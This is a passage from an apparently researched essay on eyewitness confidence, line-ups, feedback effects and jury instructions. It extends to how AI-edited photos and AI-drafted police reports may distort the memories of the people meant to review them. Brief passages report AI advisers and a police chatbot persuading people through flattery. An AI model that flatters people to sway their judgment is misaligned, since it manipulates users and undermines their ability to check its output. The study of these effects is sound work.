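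The figure for high confidence does not depend much on that assumption. A more detailed model suggested that only 35% of the suspects were guilty. But even if all 3.4 guesses had been of innocent people, 95% of the confidently chosen suspects would still have been guilty. The figure for low confidence depends on the assumption much more. By the same reasoning, nearly 11 of those 15 suspects could have been innocent, leaving only 28% guilty.

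The 97% figure does depend on the line-ups being fair. If innocent suspects attracted three times as many confident guesses as the average filler, about ten of the 71 could have been innocent, and accuracy could have been as low as 86%. The researchers tested the line-ups' fairness by giving 49 people who had seen no crime the written descriptions of the offenders and asking them to find the suspect in a sample of 30 line-ups. They picked the suspect 18% of the time, against 17% expected by chance.

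Steblay and Wells worried in 2020 that the innocent suspects might still have matched the descriptions better than the fillers did. A suspect could also look familiar for a reason the check would miss, such as the witness having found his photograph on social media. Wixted and Mickes therefore refitted their model to allow innocent suspects to stand out, and found no sign that they had. This is reassuring, but 348 line-ups may be too few to detect a small bias.

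Other evidence from the cases supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Officers reported independent evidence of guilt in 97 of the 114 cases where the witness picked the suspect, compared with 67 of the 130 where the witness picked nobody. They also reported such evidence more often when the witness was more confident, but this trend was only borderline significant (P = 0.055).

The best support comes from a laboratory study by Ayala, Smith and Wells, which used a similar procedure with 6,230 participants, and in which the researchers knew who was guilty. About 97% of confidently chosen suspects were also the right person in this study. Participants saw the culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. At 10 feet, a third of them confidently picked a suspect. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, and 89% of those picks were right. In another experiment, by Lockamyeir and colleagues,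 accuracy fell to 63% at 20 metres, but only 19 people made a confident choice.

Most people apparently know when they have had a poor view, and they lower their confidence to match. But someone who looks at an edited photograph sees the false detail clearly and from close up. They correctly sense that they had a good view, but this misleads them about the original.

### How approval makes mistaken witnesses sure

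Confidence can rise after an identification even though the witness has learned nothing new about the crime. Wells and Bradfield showed this in 1998. They asked people to pick a culprit from a line-up that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. They then told some participants, "Good, you identified the suspect," told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. They then asked everyone how certain they had been when they chose.

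People who had heard the approving remark remembered being more certain. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) reports that they also recalled a better view of the culprit, closer attention to him and an easier decision. A lawyer who tested their confidence by asking how well they had seen him would therefore get answers that the same remark had inflated. Most participants denied that the remark had affected them, but it had affected them as much as the others.

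In 2014 Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined the results of many such experiments. Approval raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation, so the average mistaken witness who heard it was surer than roughly five in six of those who heard nothing. The effect was smaller on witnesses who had chosen correctly, so approval also made confidence a less reliable sign of a correct choice.

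These experiments are stronger evidence of rising confidence than the MIT studies. Everyone had made a mistake before the researchers said anything, so the averages include no zeros from people without a false memory to rate. People also made their mistakes under the same conditions and were randomly assigned to hear the remark or not. The experiments support the general claim that outside information can make people surer of an error, but they don't show that edited pictures do so.

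Waiting does not seem to reduce the effect of an approving remark on witnesses' confidence. Wells and colleagues showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man dropping a large object down an air shaft on a roof. The experimenter then told them that the man had planted a bomb and asked them to find him in a line-up that did not include him. Some heard the approving remark at once and others 48 hours later, and some answered the questions about their confidence only after the delay. The remark had about the same effect in every case, although the researchers had expected two days to protect people by giving them time to form their own view of how sure they were.

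In an earlier experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked participants to spend three minutes thinking privately about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid before hearing the remark. This removed most of the remark's effect. Having to state their confidence straight away might help witnesses in the same way, and it would also leave a record for others to consult.

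Feedback affects real witnesses too. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports on 134 people who attended line-ups in the United Kingdom and answered questions before and after learning whom they had picked. Their earlier answers reliably distinguished those who had chosen the suspect from those who had chosen a filler. Learning the result influenced their later answers.

### What the exoneration record can show

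Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, reviewed the first 250 cases in which DNA evidence cleared someone whom an American court had convicted. Witnesses had identified the wrong person in 190 of them. Garrett obtained trial records for 161, and in virtually all of those trials the witnesses were highly confident in court. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, list what the records reveal about earlier stages of the investigation:

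| What the trial record shows | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| A witness had earlier picked a filler, another suspect or nobody | 64 (40%) |
| A witness had said they never saw the attacker's face | 15 (9%) |
| A witness testified to having been unsure at first | 34 (21%) |
| At least one of these | 91 (57%) |

In more than half of the cases, then, the witness was certain in court despite an earlier sign that they might be wrong. The record doesn't show that every mistaken witness began with doubts, however. John Wixted told a New York jury in 2019 that records of the first test existed in 91 cases and that in every one the witness had made it clear that they were not confident. But Garrett counted those 91 cases because the record revealed a problem, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the other 70, the witness may have been sure from the start, or the lawyers may not have asked.

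Police had fully recorded the identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases. Most of the evidence about the witnesses' first reactions therefore comes from their memories at trial, and the feedback experiments show how unreliable such memories are. Some witnesses who had hesitated, as Thompson did, may have sincerely testified that they had been sure all along, so the figure of 34 could be too low. The review also cannot show how often initially confident witnesses are wrong, because it includes only wrongful convictions and therefore has no data on confident witnesses who were right.

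### The dispute over confident witnesses

Berkowitz and colleagues, including Loftus, accept that low confidence at a first identification is a warning sign and that high confidence can be informative, but they object to treating high confidence as reliable on its own. In one study, for example, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

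Their more important objection is that something may have altered a witness's memory before the first line-up. They imagine a customer punching a shop assistant. In hospital, the assistant sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a different assault, decides that he is the attacker, and later confidently picks him out of a line-up. The police could meet all five of Wixted and Wells's conditions and still get a confident but mistaken identification, because the assistant had already settled on the man in the photograph.

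The researchers also looked at 703 exonerations in which a mistaken witness had contributed to the conviction. In 321 of them (46%), the innocent person had first become a suspect because of something a witness remembered, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street. In such cases, the witness may have made the mistake before the line-up that was supposed to catch it.

In *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2021) replied that they had never claimed that "confidence trumps all". They wrote that jurors had made that mistake in the DNA cases. In *Eyewitness confidence may not be ready for the courts*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2021) answered that it was still "far too risky" to assume that real witnesses who are confident at first are also highly accurate.

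The two sides have since moved closer, at least in print. In their 2025 article, Wixted and Mickes acknowledge that most real cases do not meet their conditions, and that a confident first identification is unlikely to be reliable if something has already contaminated the witness's memory. They also recommend considering other clues, such as how quickly the witness decided. Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, tested this with 229 people who each saw a single live suspect instead of a line-up, and found that identifications made both confidently and quickly were more likely to be correct.

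The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many real witnesses have an unaltered memory when the police first test it. No one has a good figure for this, and it probably depends heavily on how much witnesses have seen online. A court can still apply what both sides accept by asking what the witness saw and heard after the crime and before first saying how sure they were.

### Statements before and after an edited picture

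*Synthetic Human Memories* uses the example of a witness to illustrate the danger of AI editing. Someone photographs a scene that later becomes important to a criminal investigation. The phone's automatic filter removes some bystanders as unwanted background and keeps no copy of the original. The owner later looks at the picture and comes to remember the scene without those bystanders.

Suppose the police interview her before she looks at the picture, and she says she is fairly sure that a man was standing by the door. A month later, after looking at it several times, she says she is certain that nobody was there. The line-up research suggests giving more weight to her first statement. Her initial doubt reflects how well she saw the man, but her later certainty may come from how clearly the edited picture shows an empty doorway.

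Recording the shop assistant's confidence when the police first question her would not be enough if she had already seen the newspaper. Participants in the image experiment also gave their ratings at a first test, but they had already seen the edited pictures. A statement is protected when the witness makes it before seeing the altered material.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people about the original photographs before and after showing them edited versions, and measuring how much each person's confidence in the same detail changes. They would also need a group that answered only afterwards, since early questions can change how people respond to later misinformation.

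Outside the laboratory, early statements are less useful for edited photographs than for line-ups, where everyone knows in advance that the witness will have to identify a person. Someone who describes a holiday before seeing an edited picture of it may not mention the man by the door, because nobody knows yet that he will matter. Keeping the original photograph would be simpler, because nobody would then have to judge how far to trust the owner's memory.

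### Recognising a face and recalling a detail

The 97% figure does not carry over to memories of photographs. A witness at a line-up sees whole faces and can compare each with memory, while participants in the image experiment had to recall a masked detail. Line-ups also include fillers, who are known to be innocent, and a witness who guesses will usually pick one of them. In the image experiment, someone who guessed between "agree" and "disagree" would be right about half the time.

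The approving remark also differs from an edited picture in that it came after people had chosen, so it could change how sure they were but not whom they had picked. An edited picture gives people both a new answer and a reason to believe it.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018), Wixted, Mickes and Fisher extended the argument about first tests from recognising people to recalling events. In *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness*, Shari Berkowitz and Steven Frenda questioned how often real cases meet the necessary conditions.

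The experiments with slides and films are a closer comparison for edited pictures than line-ups are, because they tested memory for details such as tools and furniture. Several of them support giving more weight to what people say before they see altered material, but they don't show what percentage of confident early answers about a photograph would be right.

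## Whether confident errors matter more than the number of errors

Misplaced confidence may do more harm than extra errors. People who rely on someone else's memory usually can't compare it with the event, so they have to decide how far to trust it. They can ignore a detail or look for other evidence if the speaker sounds unsure, but they are more likely to act on it if the speaker sounds certain. A study that only counts errors treats doubtful and confident ones as equally bad, although only the doubtful ones come with a warning.

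The argument that confident errors matter more than the number of errors holds for some listeners and some decisions, but some of its steps have better evidence than others. For example, jurors do give weight to a witness's confidence, though only a moderate amount, and there is little direct evidence on whether people who are surer of a memory check it less.

### Two witnesses

Suppose two people see the same burglary, and each gives a detective 100 details.

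| | Witness A | Witness B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong details | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Wrong among those stated confidently | 6 of 62 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Wrong among those stated doubtfully | 24 of 38 (63%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

Witness B makes fewer mistakes than A, but if the detective believes only what each witness states confidently, he accepts 16 false details from B and only 6 from A. A's doubts help him because most of the details A is unsure about are wrong, but B's don't, because B is wrong a fifth of the time whether confident or unsure.

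The difference is larger if he has time to check some details. If he checks the 38 that A was unsure about, he finds 24 mistakes and leaves 6. If he checks 38 of B's details, he can expect to find about 8 mistakes and leave 12, because he doesn't know which details are more likely to be wrong. He would have to check about 70 of B's details to leave only 6 mistakes.

However, B also gives him more true details that he is willing to believe, 64 compared with A's 56. If he relies on A instead of B, he believes ten fewer false details but also eight fewer true ones. This is a good exchange if a false detail does at least four-fifths as much harm as a true one does good. A false detail that could send someone to prison easily meets that condition, but one that only leads to a wasted phone call may not.

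The argument is weaker if the detective knows how each witness's confidence relates to accuracy. He would then believe all of B's details, even those B is unsure of, and get 80 true ones and 20 false ones. A would be the better witness only if a false detail did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a true one did good. In practice, a detective has no track record for a stranger, which is why the stranger's confidence matters to him.

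### How far jurors go by confidence

The detective in the example follows a strict rule, but real listeners weigh confidence against other things. Psychologists have mostly studied this with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial and give a verdict. Slane and Dodson (2022) combined 35 such studies in *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* and found that confident witnesses were more persuasive by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations. Even at the top of that range, the average juror who heard a confident witness was more convinced than only about 64% of those who heard a less confident one, compared with 50% if confidence had no effect.

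Slane and Dodson call this effect modest, and it is far smaller than the detective's rule would produce. But jurors may pay even less attention to other signs of accuracy. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* describes research by Cutler, Penrod and Stuve on ten variables known to affect the accuracy of identifications. Confidence was the only one that consistently changed mock jurors' judgments of the witness's accuracy and the defendant's guilt.

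Jurors also seem not to care when the witness became confident. Slane and Dodson expected confidence at the trial to be more persuasive than confidence at the line-up, but the timing made no difference. Ignoring the timing is a mistake, because approval can make a hesitant witness certain by the time of the trial.

### What courts have told judges and juries

American courts have treated certainty as a sign of accuracy for decades. In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the US Supreme Court listed five things for judges to consider when police have used a suggestive procedure: how well the witness saw the offender, how closely they paid attention, how accurate their earlier description was, how certain they were when they identified the suspect, and how much time had passed. The victim identified Biggers seven months after the crime, when detectives walked him past her on his own. She said she had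 no doubt, and the Court allowed the identification.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey revised this approach in *State v. Henderson* (2011). One problem with the older list is that it relies on witnesses' own reports of their view, attention and certainty. A suggestive procedure can inflate all three, as the experiments with approving remarks found. The court still gave confidence some weight, but it wanted police to record it in the witness's own words before anyone gave feedback. It also called for new jury instructions. The version released in 2012 warns that a witness's confidence, "standing alone, may not indicate the reliability of the identification".

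Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested whether these instructions help. They showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the weak version, the officer running the line-up knew who the suspect was, asked leading questions, used only five photographs and praised the witness's choice. In the strong version, the officer avoided these faults. Half the viewers heard the New Jersey instruction, and the others heard a much shorter one modelled on Florida's.

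| Instruction | Voted guilty, weak identification | Voted guilty, strong identification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey | 9% | 12% |

The New Jersey instruction cut convictions by more than half, but about equally for strong and weak identifications. With 80 to 88 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points between the two. Still, the strong and weak versions differed in many ways that should have mattered, and jurors hardly responded to those differences under either instruction.

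Jurors who become more sceptical of everyone believe less of both A and B, so they discount true details along with false ones. They may also overlook a witness's early hesitation, which is one reason Wixted and Wells oppose disregarding confidence altogether. Expert testimony often has the same indiscriminate effect as the instruction. According to a summary in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, it made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, but helped them distinguish good identifications from bad in only two of the eight studies that could test for this.

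A lack of general knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *Evaluating witness testimony*, 67.8% of mock jurors given no guidance agreed that testimony often includes information a witness picked up later. They may not know how to apply this to a particular witness. Papailiou and colleagues describe a more successful attempt by Pawlenko and colleagues, who gave students a 24-slide lesson on judging identifications. Students given ordinary instructions convicted about 30% of the time whether the identification was weak or strong. Students who took the lesson convicted 16% of the time when it was weak and 55% when it was strong.

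Listeners often have signs of accuracy besides confidence, such as how the police ran the line-up, so the claim that they have no others is too strong. But few people use these signs well without training. The argument still holds in this weaker form, though it gives as much reason to teach listeners to use these signs as to worry about speakers' confidence.

### When one person persuades another

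A confident error can also spread before it reaches a detective or a jury. In an experiment from 2000, Daniel Wright, Gail Self and Chris Justice gave each person in a pair a picture story about a theft. The two stories were identical except that only one showed an accomplice. After talking, most pairs agreed about whether there had been an accomplice, and confidence ratings helped predict who had persuaded whom.

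If this happens between real witnesses, the police may hear two matching accounts and take the second as confirmation of the first. Counting each person's errors would reveal two mistakes but wouldn't show that one had caused the other. A less confident witness might have kept the first mistake to themselves.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues had this kind of spread in mind when they measured confidence, but the image experiment did not test it because nobody else heard the participants' answers. It is also unclear how much a speaker's confidence persuades people compared with other factors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with AI or human advisers, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The police chatbot similarly flattered witnesses by commending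 their attention to detail.

### Do confident people check less?

The argument also requires that people check a detail less often when they are sure of it. There is some indirect evidence for this. When Horry and colleagues let participants choose which answers to give in court, the participants held back many of the wrong ones, evidently because they doubted them. This evidence is indirect because holding back a detail is different from looking it up.

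Researchers have mostly assumed, rather than measured, that overconfident people are less willing to seek other evidence. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of how well people recognise deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things that never happened), found that people's confidence exceeded their accuracy. The researchers suggest that people who overrate their ability may be less willing to look for other evidence, but they acknowledge that they did not measure it.

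Some evidence also counts against a simple link between confidence and carelessness. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI at work, describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These are correlations between self-reports, so they can't show what causes what, but they suggest that it matters whether people are confident in AI or in themselves. Someone who trusts their own judgment may be quicker to challenge a machine.

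An altered memory could make someone confuse confidence in an AI with confidence in their own memory. Suppose an AI summary of a meeting wrongly reports that a colleague agreed to a deadline, and someone who read it later remembers the colleague agreeing. They feel confident in their memory but are relying on the summary. Their usual caution about AI wouldn't help, because they no longer know that the detail came from the summary.

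In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring confidence and checking together. They asked 917 people questions about short news videos on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Everyone could watch the videos, and some could also ask an AI assistant that had processed them. For one group, the assistant gave helpful answers in the first two rounds and plausible false ones in the third.

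In that third round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video gave the right answer about 20% of the time. With the helpful assistant, people who had not watched long videos were right about 85% of the time. Yet average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition and was only slightly lower when people had not watched the relevant part. A reader could not have told from the confidence ratings which assistant had supplied the answers.

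With short videos, the share of people who asked the assistant and then checked by watching the relevant part rose from 7.9% when it was helpful to 15.7% when it gave false answers. Some must have noticed that something was wrong. But people rated their confidence after they had answered, so the ratings can't show whether those who felt surer had checked less. The experiment also tested people's ability to find information, not their memory of something they had already seen.

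### When the AI's account changes the reviewer's memory

Many organisations that use AI rely on a "human in the loop", a person who is supposed to review the system's output and catch its mistakes. For some tasks, the reviewer checks the output mainly against their own memory. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes software that drafts a police report about what an officer did and saw; the officer then has to review the draft.

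Such drafts can contain serious mistakes. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* reports that a tool called Draft One placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, said that for the time being they would not accept police narratives written with AI. An officer is unlikely to come to believe they were at a scene they never visited, but could more easily misremember whether a suspect's hand was in his pocket or at his side. Researchers have been altering people's memories of such small details in misinformation experiments for fifty years.

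Suppose an AI draft contains ten mistakes about an arrest, and the officer remembers enough to spot eight. If reading the draft changes her memory of four of these, she corrects the other four and signs the report, believing it matches what she saw. Her supervisors see four corrections instead of eight and might reasonably conclude that the software is getting better, so oversight could fail without anyone noticing.

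An officer might also let mistakes through because she defers to the draft, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The report would contain the same errors, but an officer who has only deferred may still know that she wasn't sure, and could say so when a lawyer asks. If her memory has changed, she has no doubt to report. Telling her to be more vigilant might therefore do more to prevent deference than to correct an altered memory.

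The available experiments support parts of this account. In a study by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, misleading AI summaries made people much less accurate about a road sign. The researchers told Neuroscience News that AI mistakes can distort the memories of the people expected to correct them, but their participants were not professional reviewers.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, studied a case closer to the police example. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and returned a day later for the second part, which examined the effect of an AI-generated report. The same researchers say in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), that errors in the report distorted people's memory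 and their view of the incident. Actively looking for errors and watching the body-camera footage each gave partial protection.

Neither of these safeguards worked fully, which is worrying because a careful officer would review the draft and consult the footage. But participants knew the incident only from reading about it. An officer who made the arrest probably remembers it in more detail and may resist errors better. Claiming that reviewers become surer of the errors they absorb extrapolates further, since the image experiment gives only weak grounds for it and its participants were not reviewing anything.

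Yildirim stretches the argument further, from false memories to the 2026 American strike on an Iranian school. A Pentagon inquiry reportedly found that overreliance on an AI system was one of the causes. The system had reportedly recommended the school as a target because its data was out of date. If that is right, the strike was a terrible failure of oversight, but it did not involve false memories.

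People who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may have even less memory of their own to rely on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person approving an agent's decisions has to keep track of its plan, its goals and everything it has done. Current interfaces do little to help. If the person knows the earlier steps only from the agent's summaries, their memory is not an independent check on the next summary.

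A required review step does not guarantee that people look closely. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature that required users to confirm its work at set points. Even so, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking.

Changing the order of the work may help more. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. They also liked this arrangement less. The experiment was about decisions rather than memories, but the same order makes sense for a police report. If an officer dictates a short account before reading the draft, the draft can't have influenced that account. Similarly, a witness who states their confidence before anyone reacts to their choice can't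 have been influenced by the reaction.

### Confident errors can be easier to correct

Confident errors can be easier to correct than tentative ones. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence, and then told them the right answers. When tested again, people were most likely to have corrected the errors they had been surest of. Psychologists call this hypercorrection. One common explanation is that people are surprised to be wrong about something they felt sure of, so they pay more attention to the correct answer.

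In a possible parallel from conversation, Jones and colleagues found that advisers were more successful when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but only with people who had been very confident in their original answer. So confident people aren't necessarily closed to correction, and may even be better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

But hypercorrection requires people to learn the right answer. A student gets the test back, and a driver who is sure of the route sees an unexpected street sign. Someone who misremembers a bride's expression may never see the original photograph again, particularly if their phone has replaced it. People may also accept a correction about the capital of Australia more easily than one about something they believe they saw themselves. Some participants still endorsed false details after Greenspan and Loftus had told them the truth, which suggests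 that corrections to memory don't always work.

Feedback also affects whether people learn to distrust a bad source. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five questions with an adviser and varied how often it was right in the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on a helpful AI 67% of the time and on an AI that had argued for the wrong answer all four times only 21% of the time. Without feedback, the AI that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one 38%.

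Hypercorrection therefore weakens the argument most where mistakes come to light quickly. In a courtroom or a family album, they may never come to light. People may also check confident statements less, though researchers have hardly tested this. If they do, the errors that would be easiest to correct are the least likely to be corrected.

### The number of errors still matters

The number of confident errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share that the person states confidently. Suppose witness A makes 30 errors and states a fifth of them confidently, while witness B makes 20 and states four-fifths of them confidently. B makes 16 confident errors to A's 6, because B's share is four times as high and B's total is only a third lower. If the two shares were close enough, B would make fewer confident errors too.

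In the image experiment, the number of errors changed much more than confidence did, and the extra confidence explains at most 14% of the fall in the researchers' weighted score. On the available evidence, the number of errors is the main concern in that experiment.

A fall in resolution, as in B's case, would support the argument better. A listener can cope with someone who is always too sure by trusting them a little less. But if the speaker is as sure of wrong answers as of right ones, the listener can't use that confidence to tell them apart. The image experiment suggests that resolution fell, though the size of the fall depends on how the researchers treated people who made no errors.

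### Losing confidence in what is true

Efforts to reduce misplaced confidence can also reduce justified confidence. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people with high trust in automation accepted AI output with less scrutiny, while people with low trust rejected correct information. The New Jersey jury instruction similarly lowered convictions even when police had run the line-up properly.

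AI-generated material can have this effect without deceiving anyone. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a Media Lab study, Wolf, Samaradivakara, Pataranutaporn, Maes and others (2026) showed 100 people a series of short videos. One group began with AI-generated videos and the other with human-made ones, then both watched only human-made videos. The researchers clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated, but the first group still doubted the authenticity of the later videos more and had less confidence in their judgments.

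All of the later videos were authentic, so the extra doubt could only make people's judgments worse. If the researchers had mixed in some unlabelled AI videos, the same doubt might have helped people notice them. The study also concerned videos that people had just watched, not memories of past events. The nearest result on memory is from *Slip Through the Chat*, where people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident even in what they remembered correctly.

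A witness who loses confidence in this way becomes less useful without making any new errors. Suppose Witness A grows unsure of 20 of the 56 true details they would have stated confidently, but remains sure of the same 6 false ones. The detective now accepts only 36 true details, and the error rate among A's confident statements rises from 10% to 14%. The detective also has to check 58 doubtful details instead of 38 to find the same 24 mistakes.
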